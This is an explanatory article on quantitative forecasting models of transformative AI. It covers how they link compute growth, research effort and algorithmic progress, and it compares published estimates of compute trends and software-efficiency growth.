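# How forecasting models of transformative AI link compute growth, research stock and algorithmic progress

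## What the models track and how the quantities connect

An AI timelines model is a quantitative model that estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. The forecaster picks a target event, estimates how much computing power AI developers would need to reach it, and projects how quickly they will get there. The projection depends mainly on four quantities: the computing power available, the efficiency with which AI software uses it, the amount of research under way, and the amount already done. Early models used separate trend lines for compute and software. In many later models, the growth of one quantity depends on the others.

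### Target events

Forecasting models predict different milestones. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to estimate when "transformative AI" will arrive, a term that usually means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy instead uses AI that could "readily" automate 100% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their workflows and could do so within a year. Firms may therefore have automated far fewer tasks when AI reaches this milestone.

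Newer targets concern the automation of work inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines two in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, and a Superhuman AI Researcher also makes the project's human researchers obsolete. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts 99% automation of AI R&D in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It uses 99% because the automated share in that model approaches 100% but never reaches it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead forecasts time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

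Dates for different targets are not interchangeable. A company could replace its coders while most office work elsewhere stays the same, and Davidson assumes that research on AI software and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy. A median of 2032 for one event may therefore be consistent with a median of 2043 for another.

### Units and growth rates

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

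Write C for physical compute and S for software efficiency, meaning how many times less compute a given performance requires than in a base year. Growth in S is algorithmic progress. The product of the two is effective compute:

E = C × S

Suppose C grows 4x a year and S grows 3x. After one year a developer has four times the compute, and each FLOP achieves as much as three did a year earlier, so E has grown 12x. After two years it has grown 144x.

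Yearly factors multiply, which makes them awkward to compare, so modellers often take natural logarithms and add. The logarithmic growth rate of C is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 a year, that of S is ln 3 ≈ 1.099, and their sum, 2.485, is ln 12. In general:

growth rate of E = growth rate of C + growth rate of S

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. In the example, it is 6 months for C, 7.6 months for S and 3.3 months for E. Halving a logarithmic growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly growth factor, so compute growth that slows from 4x to 2x a year has halved.

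The example is close to the figures forecasters use. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of Davidson's model, effective compute grows about 12x a year.

Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it relies on a strong assumption. Davidson's report counts every algorithmic improvement as a saving of compute, as if enough hardware could have made up for any missing idea. The report models AGI (AI that can perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) as the result of improving and scaling up current methods, and does not account for a wholly new paradigm. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same measure in *GATE* (2025) and lists it among the model's limitations, because it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores differences between small and large training runs.

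### Stocks, flows and state variables

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. The chips in a company's data centres are a stock, and this year's purchases are a flow that adds to it. Research effort, R, is a flow that combines people's work, the experiments they run and the labour of AI systems. Research stock, Q, is the research effort accumulated over the years, discounted because teams working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

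Distinguishing the two matters for timing. If a laboratory doubles its staff overnight, R jumps at once, but Q does not, and neither does S, which depends on what researchers have already found.

A state variable is a quantity whose current value, together with those of the other state variables, determines how the model evolves. In METR's model, the modeller supplies compute and human labour as time series, and only S accumulates inside the model. The automated share of research tasks, f, is not a state variable because a formula calculates it from the values of C and S on the same date. The fullest version of the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) has more state variables: software efficiency, data, and separate stocks of compute for training, experiments and inference (running trained models, including models that do research).

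Economists call a quantity exogenous when the modeller supplies it and endogenous when the model calculates it. Compute is exogenous in METR's model and endogenous in GATE. Readers learn more about a model from this difference than from the main date it forecasts.

Notation varies from paper to paper, and the same letter can stand for different quantities. Whitfill and colleagues use E for experiment compute and A for software efficiency, while Cunningham and colleagues use C for AI capabilities.

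### Once round the loop

A developer's training compute multiplied by its software efficiency gives the effective compute, E, behind its best model, and E determines how capable that model is. The AI Futures Project and METR both express part of this capability as f, which rises along an S-shaped curve as E grows, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain.

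More capable AI adds to research effort. In METR's version, people move from the tasks AI can do to those it cannot, so each remaining task gets more human attention. More effort makes the research stock grow faster, and a larger stock makes software more efficient, although each further improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. More efficient software raises effective compute even if the amount of hardware stays the same.

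In most papers, research effort directly affects the rate at which software efficiency (S) improves, with no separate variable for research stock (Q). This is equivalent to including Q when a given research stock always corresponds to the same level of software efficiency.

Compute enters the loop in more than one place. New chips raise E immediately when a developer uses them for training. Chips used for experiments raise S some time later, and chips used to run AI systems that do research add labour. Some apparently independent algorithmic progress may therefore be a delayed effect of buying chips.

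Better AI also earns revenue or raises economic output, and some of the proceeds buy more compute. GATE includes this wider loop for the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe a single firm whose sales pay for its next data centre. The AI Futures Project and METR leave the loop out and take the path of compute as given.

The loop takes longer in practice than in the models. Whitfill and colleagues treat the steps from compute to algorithms to finished models as instantaneous, though they acknowledge that training alone takes time. Davidson leaves out the lag between developing a system and deploying it. A closed loop also doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up, because each cycle yields less than the one before if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

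### From separate trends to coupled models

Cotra's report is the starting point for most of this work. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, using several biological comparisons as anchors. The anchors she trusted most, which start from the computing power of the human brain, gave medians between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. She then separately projected falling chip prices, rising willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress. The forecast date is when the required training run becomes affordable. Davidson reports her median as 2053, while the AI Futures Project reports it as 2050.

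Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has the same architecture but estimates the compute requirement differently. Its default settings give a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but let the other quantities affect one another. In his Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do some of the research speeds up both software and chip design. It also raises economic output, which funds larger training runs. The median for AGI moved ten years earlier, to 2043. Astral Codex Ten attributes the shift to recursive self-improvement, but Davidson lists two other causes. He allowed for more spending on the largest training run, and for the possibility that developers reach full automation sooner by running their models with enormous amounts of compute.

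The models published in 2025 took different approaches. GATE puts the loop inside a standard model of economic growth in which a planner chooses how much to invest. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) focuses on software progress after AI has taken over AI research. The AI Futures Project's model drops the biological anchors and sets its compute requirement by extrapolating measured time horizons. METR's 2026 model deliberately simplifies the AI Futures model, using 8 parameters instead of 33. Cunningham and colleagues derive the conditions under which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, but give no arrival date.

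| Model | Target | Supplied from outside | Produced by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Compute requirement; trends in software, chip prices and spending | Date at which the training run becomes affordable |
| Davidson | AI that could automate all cognitive tasks | Compute requirement; pace of human investment | Software and chip efficiency, training spend, automated share, GDP |
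| GATE | Automation of economic tasks and its effect on output | Link from effective compute to automation; frictions on investment | Investment, compute, software and chip efficiency, output |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder, then superintelligence | Compute and human labour | Software efficiency, automation of coding, quality of research judgement |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons of a given length | Compute | Software efficiency, time horizon |
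| METR | 99% automation of AI research | Compute and human labour | Software efficiency, automated share |

Cotra's date now looks too late, more because of her growth estimates than because of the missing links. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions and Davidson's with later data from Epoch AI. Both had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x, combining growth of 3.6x in physical compute and 3.0x in software. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress. Cotra had based that trend mainly on a single study of image classifiers and had warned that she had spent the least time on this component. Davidson's coupled model had the same error. With the newer growth rates, it gives AGI in about 2030, so correcting the rates moved his date further than adding the links had.

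### What separate trend lines miss

The links matter most when conditions change. In the earlier example, C grows 4x a year and S grows 3x. If compute growth falls to 2x, a model with separate trend lines keeps software growing at 3x, so effective compute grows 6x a year. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, and they show that the growth rate of S then settles, within months, at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. The drop from 4x to 2x halves compute's exponential growth rate, so software's halves too, from 3x to about 1.7x a year, and effective compute grows only about 3.5x.

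After five years, the separate trends give a 7,800-fold increase in effective compute, while the coupled version gives about 500-fold. Davidson's best guess is that a 10,000-fold increase separates AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can perform all of them. An increase of that size takes 3.7 years at the original pace, 5.1 years if only compute growth slows, and 7.4 years if software progress slows too.

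Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They project that AI will first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend in time horizons continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must happen after compute growth slows.

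Automation, by contrast, speeds up progress. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take about 12 years with human investment alone, but takes about 5 years when AI contributes to research and to the economy. A trend line fitted to years in which AI did little of the research cannot show this speedup.

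Linking these quantities makes a model more realistic but requires more assumptions. The AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The choice of links can also determine the result in advance. Whitfill and colleagues make experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI labour, as they acknowledge. In METR's model, labour is also an input, so automation can speed up research even when the supply of chips does not change. Whether a linked model forecasts an earlier or later date than a simple trend extrapolation depends heavily on how much AI research is limited by experiment compute and how much by labour.

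## Compute growth: the record and the projections

A model that takes physical compute, C, as given needs a projected curve, C(t). The modeller bases the curve on how fast compute has grown and how long that pace seems likely to last. The historical record is good up to about 2024 and patchy afterwards. By 2035, the highest published projections are more than a thousand times the lowest.

### Growth in the largest training runs

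Most estimates of past compute growth come from Epoch AI, whose *Data on AI Models* covers more than 3,000 systems. For its 2024 trend analysis, Epoch AI kept only "notable" models, those with more than 1,000 citations, a record score on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users. A narrower "frontier" series contains the models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly growth factor.

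Training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Training compute for frontier models grew faster over the whole period, at 5.3x a year, but its growth slowed to 4.2x a year after about 2018. For the largest language models, it has grown about 5x a year since mid-2020. Epoch AI summarizes these trends as growth of 4–5x a year, and its later updates stay in that range.

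The slowdown around 2018 plausibly happened because researchers had outgrown the hardware they could easily get, though Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. Their earlier experiments were small compared with that hardware, so they could scale up quickly. Runs much above 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

The post-2018 figure also depends on whether it includes two outliers, the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI excludes them. Including them lowers growth since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of eleven over a decade.

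As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of 4x a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x gives 3×10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2×10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing 11.5x a year. Its series ended with AlphaGo Zero and covered only the years before the slowdown. Epoch AI's estimate, which implies a doubling every five to six months, has replaced OpenAI's. From 2018 to 2026, the largest runs would have grown about 300-million-fold at OpenAI's rate, compared with about 100,000-fold at 4.2x a year.

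### How little is known after 2024

Leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the figures that such estimates need. Even in the 2024 analysis, the 90% interval for growth since February 2022 ran from 1.5x to 11.8x a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that most estimates for the largest recent runs are uncertain and informal. They add that other estimated trends may have influenced some of these estimates, which would make them weak evidence that the trend continued.

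Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. The largest known training run it lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which implies growth of almost exactly 4x a year. But this calculation uses only two models, and both figures are estimates. No comparable public record exists for the largest runs of 2026.

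### Spending, chips and time

The compute in a training run is the product of three things:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their speed, and the length of training runs for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, their speed 1.41x, and the length of runs 1.53x. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.65x a year, while recorded training compute grew 4.17x a year.

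The numbers don't match because developers don't disclose the same details for every model, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. For models where all three quantities are known, the product grows 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the recorded total. Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, may make a smaller contribution. Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had estimates, and in those it rose about 1.1x a year.

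Forecasters often want the same breakdown in dollars, because budgets are easier to project than chip counts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. This is an amortised cost, which charges each run for the share of the hardware's working life it uses. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips therefore costs about twice as much, so multiplying 2.4x by the growth in run length would count the extra time twice. Dividing 2.4x by that growth first gives the growth in spending per day of training.

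Estimates of how quickly computation gets cheaper also vary. Epoch AI estimates that the computation AI chips provide per dollar grows by about 30% a year, while *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses 50% a year.

| Component | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Spending per day of training | 1.57x (2.4 ÷ 1.53) |
| Length of training run | 1.53x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x to 1.5x |
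| Product | 3.1x to 3.6x |
| Recorded training compute | 4.17x |

The product of the factors again falls short of the recorded growth. Rising utilisation would lift it to between 3.4x and 4.0x, and the uncertainty in the cost trend is large enough to account for the remaining gap. The cost series also begins two years before the others. The breakdown is therefore roughly right, but no single factor is reliable to the second decimal place. The 2.4x rise in cost accounts for most of the recorded growth, about three-fifths on a logarithmic scale.

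The length of training runs can't keep growing for long. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake a rival whose run is still going. At the current rate, runs would reach nine months in about 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

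If training runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in the compute used for the largest run falls from 4.17x a year to between 2.7x and 3.0x. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, at extra cost.

### The world's stock of chips

Chip sales are easier to track than training runs because companies report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It expresses sales in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that could perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so quickly that old chips make up little of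 the total.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running.

Epoch AI estimates that this stock has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. That average includes the surge after ChatGPT's release, and recent growth is slower. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. When additions grow at a steady rate, the growth of the total stock approaches that rate, because recent chips soon outnumber older ones. Consistent with this, computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, according to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. For modelling the current pace, about 2.6x is therefore a better estimate than 3.3x.

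### One laboratory and its largest run

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total compute over several years, which it reported as electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match Nvidia's sales mix for that year, and uses the power each type of chip needs once installed. By this estimate, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while its power use grew about tenfold. Capacity grew faster than power use because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

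OpenAI's capacity has therefore grown about 4x a year, close to the trend for the largest training runs. But the two measure different things and can easily separate. A laboratory's capacity is a rate, the operations its chips can perform each second, while a training run is an amount of work:

compute in the largest run = laboratory's capacity × share used for the run × length of the run

If capacity grows 4x a year and run length grows 1.4x, the compute used by the largest run grows 5.6x if the run keeps the same share of the chips. Growth of only 4x to 5x means the run's share falls by 11% to 29% a year.

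The share can fall because laboratories have other uses for their chips. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving customers in 2024, but split it about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI found that final training runs take a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, with most of the rest going to experiments. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could also do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once instead of a single much larger one.

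A leading laboratory's compute can also grow faster than the world's chip stock, but only while the laboratory can take a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies' compute grows 4x a year while the world stock grows 3x, raising their share from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world stock grows only 2.5x a year, as the newer sales figures suggest, their share would rise 1.6x a year and reach 100% between the middle and end of 2029. Their growth would have to slow towards the world's rate well before then.

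### From the record to a path

Genewein and colleagues consider what happens if the trends of the past decade continue for another. They multiply hardware improvement of 1.5x a year by investment growth of 2.5x a year and find that compute for the largest training runs would grow about 4x a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth in training compute to slow. They estimate that training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before power and other constraints stop further growth. Over a decade, that would average 2.5x a year.

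Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, assumes that C grows 2.6x a year until 2029. The yearly growth factor then falls linearly from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. Kwa chose the early part to agree with Epoch AI's estimates and the later part to approximate the AI Futures Project's path. He gives no uncertainty range for C, although he samples most of the model's other parameters from distributions.

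Whitfill and colleagues start from OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They convert dollars into FLOP by assuming that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Projected growth slows from about 2028, and after 2030 they hold it at its 2029–2030 rate.

Setting C to 1 at the start of 2026 makes these paths comparable.

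| Path | C at start of 2030 | C at start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 4x a year | 256 | 262,000 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2.5x a year | 39 | 3,800 |
| METR | 35 | 950 |
| OpenAI's spending projections | about 20 | about 100 |

The METR row assumes 2x growth in 2029, since Kwa's description does not specify the rate for that year. If growth continues at 2.6x through 2029, the values become 46 and 1,200.

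The OpenAI row is a reconstruction, because Whitfill and colleagues plot the path without listing yearly values. They observe that OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate as time horizons, which have doubled every seven months. That is 3.3x a year, or about 11-fold from the start of 2026 to the start of 2028. Compute growth of about 1.4x a year after 2028 would produce the four-year delay they find for one-month tasks, so the row uses that rate for the rest of the path. Since they date that milestone only to the nearest year, the 2035 value could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

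Growth of 1.4x a year is about what better chips would provide on a flat budget, so OpenAI's projections imply that its spending nearly levels off. The projections for the years before 2028 agree with more recent plans. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and chips keep becoming more power-efficient at the recent rate, its compute would again grow about 11-fold in two years. The projected levelling-off deserves much less trust because it comes from a 2025 budget plan for the end of the decade.

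The rows differ partly because they define compute differently. The constant trend describes the compute used in the largest training run, while Whitfill and colleagues count all of OpenAI's compute for training and experiments. METR uses a single compute variable, C, for both the best model and the research behind it, and its growth figure of 2.6x is closer to the growth of the world's chip stock than to the past growth of training runs.

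The choice of path matters more for later dates. The constant trend is about seven times METR's path at the start of 2030 and about 60 times METR's path at the start of 2033, just after METR's median date for 99% automation of AI research.

### Power, chip output and capital

Electricity is the most visible constraint. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to a July 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If OpenAI kept tripling its power capacity each year, it would need about 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029, more than all AI computing worldwide uses now. Its plans for 2027 already imply slower growth, about 2.5x a year.

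So far, developers have kept finding sites and power. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

Chip supply was tight in 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% during the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Memory has become a larger part of the cost of chips. It makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

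Chip supply alone probably doesn't prevent training compute from growing 4x a year until 2030. Starting from Grok 4, that rate leads to a training run of about 2.6×10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could by then supply enough chips for a single run of between 10^29 and 5×10^30 FLOP. The lower end of that range requires 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025.

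Capital looks like the harder limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The cloud and internet companies that pay for most of it have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

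Investors also have reasons to slow their spending before they run out of money. Epoch AI argues that they will fund expansion in steps, waiting to see what each generation of products earns before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and selling the product, so investors wait longer for evidence about returns.

Once leading laboratories can no longer gain a larger share of total investment, compute growth of 4x a year requires that total to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world economy's present output. Even at the current growth rate of 70% a year, it would reach $41 trillion, roughly a third of present output. Compute can keep growing 4x a year until 2035 only if AI makes the economy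 grow far faster than it does today, and checking whether it would requires a model that calculates investment internally.

METR's path would require much less money, but still a lot. If computation per dollar improves 1.3x a year, better chips account for a factor of about 11 in the 950-fold growth by 2035. The remaining factor of about 90 must come from elsewhere. A laboratory in OpenAI's position, with 10–15% of the world's chips, could increase its compute at most seven- to tenfold by taking over all the rest. Even then, the money invested in the world's chip stock would have to grow about tenfold.

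If investment stopped growing, compute would still increase for some years, because each year's purchases would add to the stock and the chips would keep improving. C would therefore stop growing around 2030 only if there were a collapse in spending or a deliberate halt.

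## Algorithmic progress: how it is measured and whether it depends on scale

Analysts can estimate compute by counting chips, but they have to infer software efficiency, S, from how well models perform given the compute that went into them. Researchers' central estimates of its growth range from 1.6x to 60x a year. If C grows 4x a year, effective compute increases 10,000-fold in about five years at the lowest of these rates and in about 20 months at the highest.

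Most estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Recent experiments suggest that this is false for the biggest algorithmic advance in language models so far.

### Software efficiency as a residual

Researchers measure growth in S by comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach the same level of performance at two dates. Suppose a model released in January 2023 took 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 60% on a test, and a model released in January 2025 also scores 60% but took only 10^23 FLOP. The newer software needs a tenth of the compute, so S grew tenfold in two years, or 3.2x a year.

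Such pairs are rare. The newer model usually used more compute and scores higher, so the researcher has to work out how much of the improvement the extra compute would have produced with the old software. This requires a scaling law, a fitted relationship between compute and performance for models that share software. If the 2025 model took 4×10^24 FLOP, and the scaling law shows that the 2023 software would have needed 4×10^25 FLOP to reach the same score, S again grew tenfold.

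Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of compute to train, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI converts the difference in scores into compute, using the relationship between the two in OpenAI's conventional models, and estimates software progress of 2x to 5x a year. Over five years, that is about 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

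In logarithmic growth rates, the calculation is:

growth of S = (growth of performance ÷ slope) − growth of C

The slope is the percentage by which performance rises when effective compute rises 1%. S is therefore a residual, the part of the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, which economists use to estimate productivity growth. Both residuals include the effects of whatever the researcher left out, so S includes the effects of better training data and of any error in the compute estimates.

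Whitfill and colleagues applied this formula to METR's time horizons. They estimated the slope from two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share nearly the same software. A 1% increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

Time horizons that double every seven months have a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by the slope gives a growth rate of 2.62 for effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues report a growth rate of 1.265 for S, or 3.5x a year, which implies that C grew about 3.9x a year in their sample.

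Small changes in the slope greatly change the estimated growth of S. With a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.45, the same arithmetic gives 5.0x a year, and with 0.50 it gives 2.8x. Their 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x. The slope may also be lower for large models, since the gains from compute levelled off somewhat at the top of both families, which would mean that S has grown faster than 3.5x a year.

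### The main estimates

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models and found the details they needed for 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each model's score was its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two collections of English text.

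They start from a known scaling law:

loss = L₀ + a/N^m + b/D^n

N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), D is the amount of training text, L₀ is a floor that no model can go below, and the other letters are constants. Effective quantities replace N and D and grow exponentially over time, at rates g_N and g_D, even if the actual quantities stay the same. A better algorithm therefore has the same effect as a larger model or more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of S is g_N + g_D.

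The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means S grew 2.7x a year (interval 1.8x to 5.3x), which forecasters usually round to 3x. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that performed well on models they had left out of the fit.

The method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on any given date, which is clearly untrue. This could bias the results in either direction. For example, if researchers publish small models only when the algorithms are unusually good, the results will understate the contribution of compute and overstate that of software. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that such biases could be large enough that true growth is up to nine times slower than estimated.

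The data also end in 2023, and loss is a poor guide to what recent models can do. Benchmarks, or standard tests, cover more abilities, but developers often reach the top scores within months, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using this equation:

score = σ(k × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

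Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and k describes how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. The equation simplifies capability to a single number. Anthropic's models, for example, score higher than it predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images.

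On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Combining the scale with training compute suggests that S grew about 6x a year, though the uncertainty is very wide.

Epoch AI gives a higher best guess of 10x a year for software progress across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgement based on the literature rather than a statistical fit, because developers publish too little about the compute they use after the initial training stage. Anson Ho wrote the piece that gives this estimate and also led the studies that found 3x and 6x, so the three figures are not independent.

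The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, it selects the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time.

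The median line for 2023–2025 shows a 16x improvement each year. An average of the lines, using the author's subjective weights, gives about 60x, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The author expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

| Estimate | Evidence | Growth in S per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
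| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks on one scale | About 6x | Very wide |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature, all training stages | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a fixed benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, forecast for the next year) |

Several other figures are close to 3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 estimate alongside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one figure is a guess and another is based on prices instead of training compute.

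### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different stages of training. The 3x figure describes pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over two years, that gain would raise the annual rate from 3x to about 9.5x, close to Epoch AI's best guess.

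However, reasoning models cost much more to run. S counts only training compute, so it includes the benefit of longer reasoning but not the higher running cost. A forecaster who uses the 10x figure should check whether the forecasting model also accounts for the extra inference compute.

The estimates also track different developers. MIRI's lines start when a large model first reaches a capability level, then follow the smaller models that later match it. Later developers have an advantage because they can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold arises only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

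The catch-up rate helps predict how soon others can match a leading system. Using it to forecast the first transformative system would put the date too early, because the developer of the best model has no stronger model to copy.

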